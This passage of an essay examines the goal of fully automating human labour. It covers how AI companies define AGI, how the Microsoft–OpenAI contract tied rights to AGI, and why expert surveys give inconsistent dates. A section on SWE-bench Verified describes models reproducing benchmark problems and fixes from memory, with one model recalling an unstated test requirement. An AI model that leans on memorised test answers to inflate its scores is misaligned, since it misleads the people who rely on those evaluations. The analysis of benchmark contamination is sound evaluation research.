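# The goal of automating all human labour, and why progress toward it is hard to measure

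## The goal of automating all human labour

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with general ability at or above the human level. People disagree about what that ability consists of and how to tell whether a machine has it. Some define AGI by what a system can learn or reason about, while others define it as a system that can do most or all of the work people are now paid to do. Some of the largest AI companies aim to build AGI, and at least one small company aims to automate every job.

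Full automation of labour is the state in which machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses them for it. To judge how near that state is, researchers need to distinguish tasks from occupations. A task is one piece of work with an output, such as a tax return or a repaired pipe. An occupation is the changing set of tasks, relationships and responsibilities that someone is paid to handle. Researchers nearly always test AI systems on tasks, and much of the difficulty in measuring progress comes from using those results to judge whether a system could do a whole job.

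### The companies' own words

The best-known definition of AGI in terms of work comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In its 2018 Charter, a one-page statement of how it means to pursue its mission, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI said it would try to build such systems itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build them. OpenAI therefore describes the ability to automate most work as a feature of the systems it wants to exist, but the Charter does not propose that people should stop working.

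OpenAI has not always used the same definition of AGI. Its post about preparing for AGI described it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This description does not mention work, so a system could meet it without being able to do physical jobs such as bricklaying.

By April 2026 OpenAI was putting less emphasis on AGI. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), repeated the mission sentence but used the term only twice and did not define it, whereas the much shorter Charter uses it 12 times. Altman wrote more about spreading access to AI, prosperity, and products that let users do "increasingly valuable tasks". The German technology site heise online compared the two documents in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) and concluded that OpenAI had played down AGI as its ultimate goal. In a June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) again stated its mission without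 defining AGI.

OpenAI no longer repeats the wording of its AGI definition, and the versions other people circulate have drifted from it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, said that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system that "can perform all economically valuable work as well as or better than humans". This version changes "most" to "all", which makes the definition much harder to meet, and "outperform" to "as well as or better than", which makes it slightly easier. The version on heise online is weaker, saying that AGI surpasses humans "in many aspects". These differences matter because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls it reasonable to see Astra as the first model of an "AGI era", and whether readers agree will depend on which version they remember.

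The start-up Mechanize states this goal more explicitly. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil launched it in April 2025. All three came from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI progress and runs its own tests. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025), they promised simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data that would "enable the full automation of the economy". They measured their potential market by total wages, which are about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. Mechanize's current home page gives its long-term goal as "the automation of all valuable work in the economy", starting with software engineering.

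The company builds practice environments and sells them to AI developers, but does not train models itself. In these environments, a model attempts tasks such as adding a design feature or debugging an application. The model gets a grade for each attempt, and the grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens behaviour that scores well. In their launch statement, Barnett and colleagues wrote that the models of early 2025 fell short because they were unreliable, could not keep track of long stretches of material, and could not carry out a long plan "without going off the rails".

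The other large developers describe their goals more vaguely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against the public's. According to Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*, its legal purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's "long-term benefit". On its home page, Anthropic says it wants to secure the benefits of AI and mitigate the risks. Neither statement mentions AGI or replacing workers.

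Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, writes on its site that AI, and ultimately AGI, could drive one of the greatest transformations in history. It also says its technologies could "transform work", but does not say what work would become. Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* gives its mission as to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Google Cloud, part of the same group, has described AGI as AI that can "match human intelligence across a range of tasks", a standard that could be very easy or very hard to meet, depending on the range of tasks.

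Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, announced its merger with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. He described their mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" (Fortune, 2026).

Meta has publicly rejected the goal. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter on "superintelligence", AI well beyond human ability. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), he argued that it should serve people's personal needs and not eliminate valuable jobs. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* contrasts this vision with that of others in the industry, whom it does not name, who want superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live on "a dole of its output". The phrase is almost identical to the one on Mechanize's home page, though Meta may have been referring to larger rivals.

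Of these six companies, only Mechanize says its goal is to automate all work. OpenAI has defined AGI in terms of most work, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not state the goal. But a mission statement is weak evidence of what a company is building. Mechanize describes its customers as the leading AI labs. If that is accurate, some developers whose mission statements don't include this goal are paying for training material that Mechanize designed to automate jobs.

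### Five distinctions

People who argue over how close full automation is often have different targets in mind, and at least five distinctions separate them.

Automating most work can fall far short of automating all of it. OpenAI never specified whether "most" referred to jobs, hours or wages. If it meant wages, a system that could do the work that earns 51% of US wages would qualify. By Mechanize's figure for the United States, that would still leave nearly $9 trillion a year of work that only people could do.

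OpenAI's definition covers physical work such as nursing, roofing and cooking, because it is economically valuable. Mechanize's goal covers it too, and *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) describes a future with thousands of robots for every human being. However, *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Besiroglu's "immediate focus" is white-collar work, which doesn't need robots. Most tests of AI also favour office tasks, because they are easy to set up, repeat and grade. A perfect score on such a test would not show whether AI can do physical work such as plumbing.

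A machine may also be able to do a job for years before anyone uses it for that. Employers have to trust it and reorganise their business around it, and in licensed trades the law may have to change first. OpenAI's definition concerns ability, while "full automation of the economy" suggests actual use. The precedent Barnett and colleagues choose was slow. Mechanical reapers, power looms and electric motors gradually made children's labour unnecessary over the 19th and 20th centuries, and schooling and the law changed along with them.

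Whether AI replaces human workers also depends on price. If an AI system drafts a contract as well as a solicitor but costs three times as much, the client will stay with the solicitor. The word "outperform" in the Charter does not specify whether cost matters, whereas the usual definition in surveys of AI researchers requires machines to be cheaper as well as better.

The list of jobs also changes over time. A machine that could do every job that exists today might still leave many people employed, if they moved into new occupations. Full automation in the strict sense requires machines to do those new jobs too, as they appear, so no test with a fixed set of tasks can establish that it has been achieved.

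### The case for the goal and the case against it

Mechanize's founders do not promise that workers will keep their wages. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to make wages collapse, "potentially below subsistence level", and argue that most people will end up far richer anyway. (Six months earlier Besiroglu had said, by Dyos's account, that wages would rise, because people would be worth more in roles that AI cannot perform. Under full automation there are no such roles, so the later position is the consistent one.)

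Barnett and colleagues argue that people who lose their wages to automation could still receive income from investments, rent and government transfers. They expect output to multiply when machines take over the jobs, because an AI workforce can grow as fast as people can build the hardware, while a human workforce takes decades to grow. They call a tenfold rise in output "very conservative" and calculate that, if US tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They compare the future human race to the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6% of that country's workforce, retire as early as 50 and draw minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month.

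Barnett and colleagues argue from the history of public social spending that the owners of the machines will share the wealth. In developed countries, this spending has risen from single-digit percentages of national output in the early 20th century to between 15 and 35 percent now, even though rich people would presumably have preferred otherwise. Barnett and colleagues infer that the wealthy have less political power than most people suppose, and that redistribution will keep growing as output does.

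This is the weakest part of the case. The welfare states in that record grew up in countries whose governments and employers needed workers, which gave workers bargaining power because they could strike or quit. Full automation would remove that power. The central argument of the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's 2022 essay *The Turing Trap* is that as machines become better substitutes for human labour, workers lose economic and political bargaining power to whoever controls the machines. He argues that a society can then get stuck, because people without power cannot improve their share. Qatar fits his worry at least as well as it fits Mechanize's hope, since migrants, who make up 94% of the workforce, do not qualify for most of the benefits. Barnett and colleagues concede that people with no capital might "perhaps even starve", and they call the risk quite small only for citizens of high-income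 democracies, where a minority of the world's population lives.

Brynjolfsson's second argument is that machines that only imitate human work can create limited value. He imagines an inventor in ancient Greece who built machines to do every task of the time, such as herding, pottery, weaving and mending carts. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but still no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the gain in living standards since then came from things that nobody could do before. He therefore wants developers to build tools that extend what people can do, and he thinks that technologists, managers and governments all have too much incentive to replace workers instead. Mechanize's founders would answer that their machines will invent new goods too, and their essay lists many, from fusion power to reversed ageing. If they are right, the argument from ancient Greece is much weaker, but the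 argument about power is unaffected.

Other critics object on safety grounds. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu that his company was "the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI". Dyos quotes her reply along with complaints that Epoch AI's research had been contributing to the development of stronger models.

In *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise a different objection, to AGI as a goal for science. They argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus, in which researchers appear to share a goal but mean different things by it. They also argue that vague goals make for poor experiments, because nobody can say what result would count as failure. One can accept this second point without sharing their view of AGI. They recommend that researchers name specific goals,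 accept that there will be several, and let more people help choose them.

### How a benchmark works, and how one failed

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, is a good example to examine because its own sponsor publicly criticized it in detail.

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Each problem is a real bug report or feature request that a user of one of 12 open-source projects written in Python submitted and a human programmer resolved. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the problem. Automated tests, which the model does not see, then check the change. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while the rest check that the change has not broken anything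 that worked before. The model solves a problem only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of problems it solves.

Many of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair because they had vague descriptions or tests that rejected good answers. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs software around it, called a harness or scaffold, before it can take such a test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a typical arrangement. The model works as an agent, which means it issues a command, sees the result and then decides what to do next. Epoch AI's harness gives the model a command line and tools for editing files, and tells it after every turn how much of its text allowance remains. The harness also blocks internet access and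 deletes the later history of each project, which contains the human solution.

The test setup affects the score. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and text limits, then reran key models. Their results improved significantly, although the models had not changed. The effort testers put into bringing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. A published score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and a low score may mean only that testers put little effort into elicitation. A smaller difference is how many of the 500 problems each tester runs. Epoch AI runs 484, OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for one of its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that its own omissions barely change the result.

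By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Progress had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

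Most of the faulty tests were too narrow, a flaw that affected 35.5% of the audited problems. In one problem, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a programmer who fixes the bug correctly but picks another name fails. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. One such problem came from a change that repaired three bugs, and its tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

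The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. A model that solved all the other problems and none of these would score roughly 84%. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates one system from another, and on these figures SWE-bench Verified was close to saturation at 80.9%. A score of 95% or 100% would be suspicious, because the model would have had to guess many requirements it hadn't been given.

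A model might also have seen the test problems or their answers in its training data, which is called contamination. The 12 projects are public and popular, and AI developers train on public code. OpenAI grew suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. To pass the tests for one of them, a solution needed a parameter that the description did not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered this parameter from the project's release notes.

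OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set, with up to 15 turns for each. All three reproduced details of some problems from memory. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, produced details of the description and the exact fix. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and had people read the worst cases. It published examples but no overall rate, so the audit does not show how much of any model's score came from memory.

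Faulty tests lower the score and contamination raises it. The two defects also interact, because a model that has seen the original repair knows the function name that other models would have to guess. Some tests may be too lenient and accept wrong answers, but the audit could not detect this. OpenAI examined problems that a model tended to fail, which is where overly strict tests show up. Overly lenient tests would be among the problems that the model passed.

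Even a clean version of SWE-bench Verified would have had limited construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Fixing a bug that someone else has already found and written up is only one of a software engineer's many tasks. Engineers also have to work out what a client wants and decide when a feature is not worth building, which the benchmark does not test.

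OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, which once estimated that 5–10% of the problems were bad, now labels it "Flawed". For now, OpenAI recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which its probe found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In the longer run, it favours tasks that experts write in private and trained reviewers grade by hand. Such tests cost far more to make, and they are hard for outsiders to check because, unlike the engineers who caught the `get_annotation` problem, outsiders cannot see the code, the description and the tests.

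## The Microsoft and OpenAI contract that had to define AGI

Starting in 2019, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its main early investor, made valuable rights depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. The companies first left that decision to OpenAI's board, reportedly added a profit test in 2023, brought in an expert panel in 2025, and stopped making the deal depend on AGI in 2026.

### The original terms

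In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and supplied computing power in exchange for access to its technology. OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), follows this exception through later versions of the deal. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* (2026) suggests that the exception was probably an easy concession to make in 2019, when AGI was still an abstract question.

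The 36-page 2019 contract defines AGI in almost exactly the words of OpenAI's Charter. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the text became public only as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The phrase "most economically valuable work" can be vague in a charter, which only states an aim, but Willison points out that an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs "something a little more concrete".

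OpenAI's board had the right to declare AGI. The technology writer M.G. Siegler called this a huge conflict of interest and added that the board had to consult Microsoft. The board's task was also odd because OpenAI itself had written in February 2023, as VentureBeat recalled, that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". The board would have had to choose that point, which would have ended Microsoft's rights.

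Neither company was neutral about declaring AGI, because both had a lot of money at stake. Microsoft eventually put in about $13 billion, and its planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* (2026). Microsoft would have gained most if nobody ever declared AGI. An early declaration would have freed OpenAI from obligations to its biggest partner, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about this. Windows Central, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, wrote that some Microsoft executives had been sceptical about the clause but agreed to it. Microsoft could have sued OpenAI for declaring AGI in bad faith, though the case might have taken a very long time.

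### The profit test

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information described a second definition, from an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the companies. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to. OpenAI put that total at about $100 billion in documents it gave to investors. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the companies added this condition to the older one about outperforming humans, so a system would have had to meet both.

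As a way to protect investors, the condition makes sense. OpenAI had capped what its early backers could earn, and under the profit test it could not use AGI to end Microsoft's rights until it had systems capable of earning them the full amount. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* objected that AGI is a technical term and that the companies had turned it into a measure of business success. (The article assumed that the $100 billion meant annual profit, but the passage in The Information refers to a total.)

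Profit is a poor proxy for general ability because it also depends on prices, costs and competitors. A company could build a machine that does every office job and still lose money on it, if rivals sold equally good machines for less or if the computing cost more than customers would pay. A company can also make enormous profits without one. Apple and Alphabet have each earned around $100 billion in a single year, mostly from phones and advertising. When The Information published its report, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The condition could therefore have blocked a declaration for years, whatever OpenAI's models could do.

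A profit figure is easier to verify than the Charter's wording because accountants can check it. The reported test lost much of this advantage because it depended on whether the systems had the *ability* to generate the profits, which someone would have had to judge by forecasting years of sales, prices and costs. OpenAI would have had a reason to make the forecast optimistic, and Microsoft to dispute it.

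### The expert panel

The companies announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) said that it would still be the one to declare AGI, but that an independent expert panel would now verify the declaration.

The new terms also reduced what Microsoft could lose. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Three other benefits still depended on AGI:

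- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its position as the only cloud provider through which developers could connect their software to OpenAI's models, would be exclusive only until AGI.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Reuters put the share at about 20%.

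Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI on its own. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, the contract would limit the computing power used for its models.

Under the published terms, the panel would act only after OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI stood to gain from a positive verdict, which would end the revenue share, so the panel was the main protection against a premature claim. To judge a claim properly, it would have needed a criterion, evidence, access to the system and independence from both companies.

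The Charter's definition would not have been enough as a criterion, because the panel would still have had to decide how to count "most" work and whether a machine had to beat the average worker or the best one. Reuters added that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define, and that it may be impossible to measure a machine's performance at a job before anyone uses it there, particularly where legal or ethical concerns slow its use.

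The panel could have used test results or records of real work as evidence, but tests cover only a sample of tasks, and customer records show only what people have chosen to do with a system, which may be far less than it can do. Because a model's score depends partly on its harness, the panel would also have needed to run the system with enough computing power to get its best performance. If price mattered, the panel would have needed to know OpenAI's costs. OpenAI controlled access to almost all of this information and to the system.

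The panel's independence might have been just as hard to secure. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the two companies were to appoint the panel themselves. Reuters contrasted their deal with biotech mergers, in which a buyer may owe an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date. The FDA is independent of both companies and does not have to invent a procedure for their contract. Reuters also pointed to catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster such as a hurricane strikes. Vague early contracts led to disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane. Later bonds moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a specified place.

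The October statement did not name the panel's members, its criterion or its method, as The Decoder noted. The Decoder also reported that in a joint podcast Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no shared definition of AGI or timeline for it. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to another Decoder article. Nadella had dismissed claims to have reached AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking", as quoted by Reuters, and said the real test would be the world economy growing at 10%.

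Late in 2025 Altman went further and said on a podcast that "we built AGI", adding that people had hardly noticed. Taken literally, this was the declaration that the contract entitled only his company to make, but the companies do not seem to have treated it as one. On 27 February 2026, the day it announced new funding and partners, OpenAI (2026) published a *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft*, which said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. The statement described neither, so readers could not tell from it whether the profit test still applied.

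By then AGI may also have been a condition of a second deal. Reuters, citing The Information, wrote that Amazon's contribution to OpenAI's $110 billion fundraising could depend on whether OpenAI went public or achieved AGI. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had stopped making deals that end when AGI arrives, because AGI was now a "near-term thing".

### The end of the trigger

On 27 April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively.

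The announcement does not mention AGI, so readers at first had to infer that the clause had ended. Willison concluded this from the phrase about technology progress, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) called the phrase an apparent reference to the clause. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported this reading in September, when he told reporters that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger.

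The companies used a date and a sum of money in place of AGI, and both are easy to check. According to Mint, The Information put the cap at $38 billion, citing one unnamed source, and Reuters could not immediately verify the figure. If OpenAI paid a 20% share of its revenue, it would reach that cap after taking in $190 billion.

The amendment does not prove that an expert panel would have failed, because the companies had other reasons to simplify their deal, including OpenAI's wish to work with Amazon and Google and its possible stock market listing. In their three statements, the companies did not name a panel member, describe a method or report a verdict, so there is no public evidence of how well the panel would have worked.

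The trial that made the 2019 contract public did not settle the meaning of AGI either. The Information observed that AGI was ever-present in the courtroom but "eluded direct discussion". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that the case was about broken promises and was not a technical dispute.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing before the launch, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". The New Stack reported these remarks, and Siegler quotes its report at length in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

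Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI. He said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

His claim is most plausible as a description of gradual change. Brockman told reporters, according to Forlini, that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had originally predicted. He emphasized Astra's ability to use a computer as a person does. Much office work consists of operating ordinary software, so a model with this skill can attempt a wide range of tasks without a special tool for each one. OpenAI's examples include laying out a circuit board, building a 3D city scene and drafting a tax return. Astra also scored far higher than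 earlier models on puzzles designed to be unfamiliar. Such a system can reasonably be called "general", and it comes closer to OpenAI's looser definition of AGI, "generally smarter than humans", than to the Charter's.

The Charter requires AGI to outperform people at tasks, which is different from being able to attempt many of them. Forlini described the launch video as "staged", and Axios cautioned that it was not yet clear whether Astra could do such advanced work in the real world without critical errors. If each reader may decide whether a model is AGI, no result could show that Brockman was wrong.

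Siegler replied that AGI had become "a marketing term", that Brockman was treating it as one, and that OpenAI had no reason not to use it to its advantage. He also thought the declaration undercut the real progress behind Astra. Nothing would change overnight, he wrote, and his computer still couldn't get his mother home from the airport. He was more interested in OpenAI's statement that earlier models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. He argued that if AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI, that would matter far more than any AGI announcement.

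Nobody outside OpenAI verified the claim. Brockman said that the US government had reviewed Astra before its release and asked for no changes, but The Next Web pointed out that the review was voluntary and that the release did not need government approval. The review also did not test for AGI. Six months earlier, a formal declaration from OpenAI would have gone to the expert panel and put Microsoft's revenue share at risk, but by September 2026 Brockman's claim that AGI had arrived had no effect on the contract.

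### Whether anyone could observe the milestone

A year before the launch, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no such announcement could be confirmed at the time. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and its use had immediate consequences. They argue that AGI has neither property, because no particular level of ability has special significance and the economic effects of AI will take decades to appear while companies develop products, train staff and reorganise their work.

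They divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each. They place the Charter's definition in the first kind, which concerns a system's impact on the world. Whether machines outperform people at most valuable work depends partly on the laws and organisations around them, so they call it a "category error" to look for the answer by testing a system in a laboratory. In their example, no AI could fully replace a medical researcher, however capable it was, because society will not let an AI system run large experiments on people unsupervised.

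Definitions of the second kind require a humanlike inner process, such as real understanding, which is hard to observe. Definitions of the third kind use behaviour in controlled settings, usually benchmark scores, which encourages developers to build systems that beat the benchmark without being useful elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can identify AGI only after seeing its effects.

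The history of the contract supports much of this. OpenAI and Microsoft first defined AGI by its impact and reportedly had to add a financial condition. They then promised a panel without publishing how it would decide, and finally chose a date and a cap. Brockman also relied on hindsight when he suggested that future observers might see Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival.

But the case contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a company's declaration of AGI would have "no implications for businesses". When they published the essay, in 2025, such a declaration could have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. They could answer that lawyers created this consequence, not AGI itself. That is a fair defence of their view that no natural threshold exists, but it also means that an arbitrary threshold can matter a great deal once people attach money to it.

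Two companies can agree on an artificial threshold even if no natural one exists. OpenAI and Microsoft could have specified a set of tasks, a pass mark, a maximum cost and an outside examiner, and the result would have been easy to observe. But OpenAI would then have had a strong financial reason to train its models on those tasks, and a pass would have been much weaker evidence that the models could do all the other work people do.

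## Surveys that ask when machines will do all work

Forecasters can describe a level of ability and ask people when they expect machines to reach it, even though OpenAI and Microsoft never published a way to recognise AGI. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers this way in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey. The respondents have published at leading AI venues.

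### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts asks about two targets, one defined by tasks and the other by occupations. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, *high-level machine intelligence* means that machines working without human help can do "every task" to a higher standard than people and at a lower cost. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the 2023 survey, *full automation of labour* means that, whatever the occupation, machines "could be built" that would do it better than people and at a lower cost. AI Impacts told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury.

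Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. A surgeon examines patients, decides whether to operate, operates, and explains the risks to families. Combining these tasks is itself a task. If machines do all of this better and more cheaply, it is hard to see why a surgeon would still be needed. Grace and her co-authors recognised this themselves. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*, they wrote that achieving high-level machine intelligence "seems to either imply having already achieved" full automation or suggest being close to it.

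The researchers' answers do not fit this logic. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116, 69 years later. The other three surveys showed the same inconsistency.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
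| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(The 2016 paper gives full automation as 122 years away, hence 2138.)

AI Impacts calculates these years by averaging all respondents' probabilities for each year and finding the year in which the average reaches 50%. The results are often called medians, but they are not the median respondent's answers. This method gives sceptics a lot of influence. If a third of respondents see no chance of full automation by some date, the rest must average 75% for the combined figure to reach 50%.

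The two forecasts are much closer together at lower probabilities. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037. This pattern would appear if a sizeable group of respondents gave full automation very little chance this century.

AI Impacts collected the 2024 survey answers that December but did not publish them until September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at any of six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now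 publish less at such venues. The answers also predate all models released in 2025 and 2026.

Between 2016 and 2024 the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years to 18. A common criticism of AI forecasts is that forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever anyone asks them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls this a "moving horizon" bias, though the evidence comes from a small dataset. The 2024 answer falls inside that range, but the 2016 answer was far outside it. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were run before and after ChatGPT's release. The expected date moved 12 years closer between them.

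### Why the two dates differ

According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the 2024 survey do not know why the gap is so large, although they think that differences in the definitions and questions may contribute. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants answered the question about tasks and others the question about occupations. This makes the gap easier to understand, because no one had to justify giving both answers.

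The two groups also had different preparation. In 2023, AI Impacts asked the 774 people who answered the question about full automation when machines could fully take over the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked them to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated, before asking about all occupations. People who have just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date. This is the best-documented difference between the groups, but everyone who answered the question about all occupations had answered the same preliminary questions, so the results cannot show how many years those questions added. AI Impacts could measure this by omitting them for half of the respondents.

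The form of the question may also matter. AI Impacts asks respondents either for the year by which a milestone has, say, a 50% chance of being feasible, or for the probability that it will be feasible by a stated year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* confirms that experts give substantially different answers when survey questions are framed differently. However, AI Impacts used both forms for both targets, so this effect should move both dates. It could explain part of the gap only if it affected forecasts of distant events more.

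Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. As Tom Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, analysts have to fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. If someone gives full automation a 25% chance by the latest year on the form, their 50% date depends on the shape of the curve the analyst chose. This happens more often with targets that seem further away, so the 2116 and 2098 dates probably depend more on that choice than 2047 and 2042 do.

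Respondents may also think of a job as more than its tasks. They might picture a head teacher whom parents trust, or a manager who takes the blame when a project fails. The instruction to ignore intrinsic human advantages should have excluded some of this, but it is unclear which advantages count as intrinsic. The only direct evidence for this explanation is the gap itself. The mistake could also be in the answers about tasks. People who read "every task" may think of short, tidy tasks like those in a benchmark. If so, 2042 is too early, and 2098 may be closer to what they would say about real work.

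Finally, some respondents may have read "could be built" as "will be used". Mowshowitz asked whether researchers expected to have AI that does everything better than people and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". Such a delay is very strange in a forecast of what machines can do, but a delay of decades is much easier to believe in a forecast of when employers will have replaced everyone. AI Impacts evidently anticipated this misreading, since it told respondents to think about feasibility, but the published dates don't show how many followed the instruction.

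Several of these explanations may be true at once. They all suggest that neither date is a firm estimate of when full automation will be possible. AI Impacts would learn more by asking the same people both questions, and having those who give different dates explain why, than by collecting another few thousand separate answers.

### Other targets and how to settle them

The AI Impacts questions have no procedure for deciding when the target has been met, and nobody will score the respondents' answers. Two other forecasting projects specify how they would resolve their questions.

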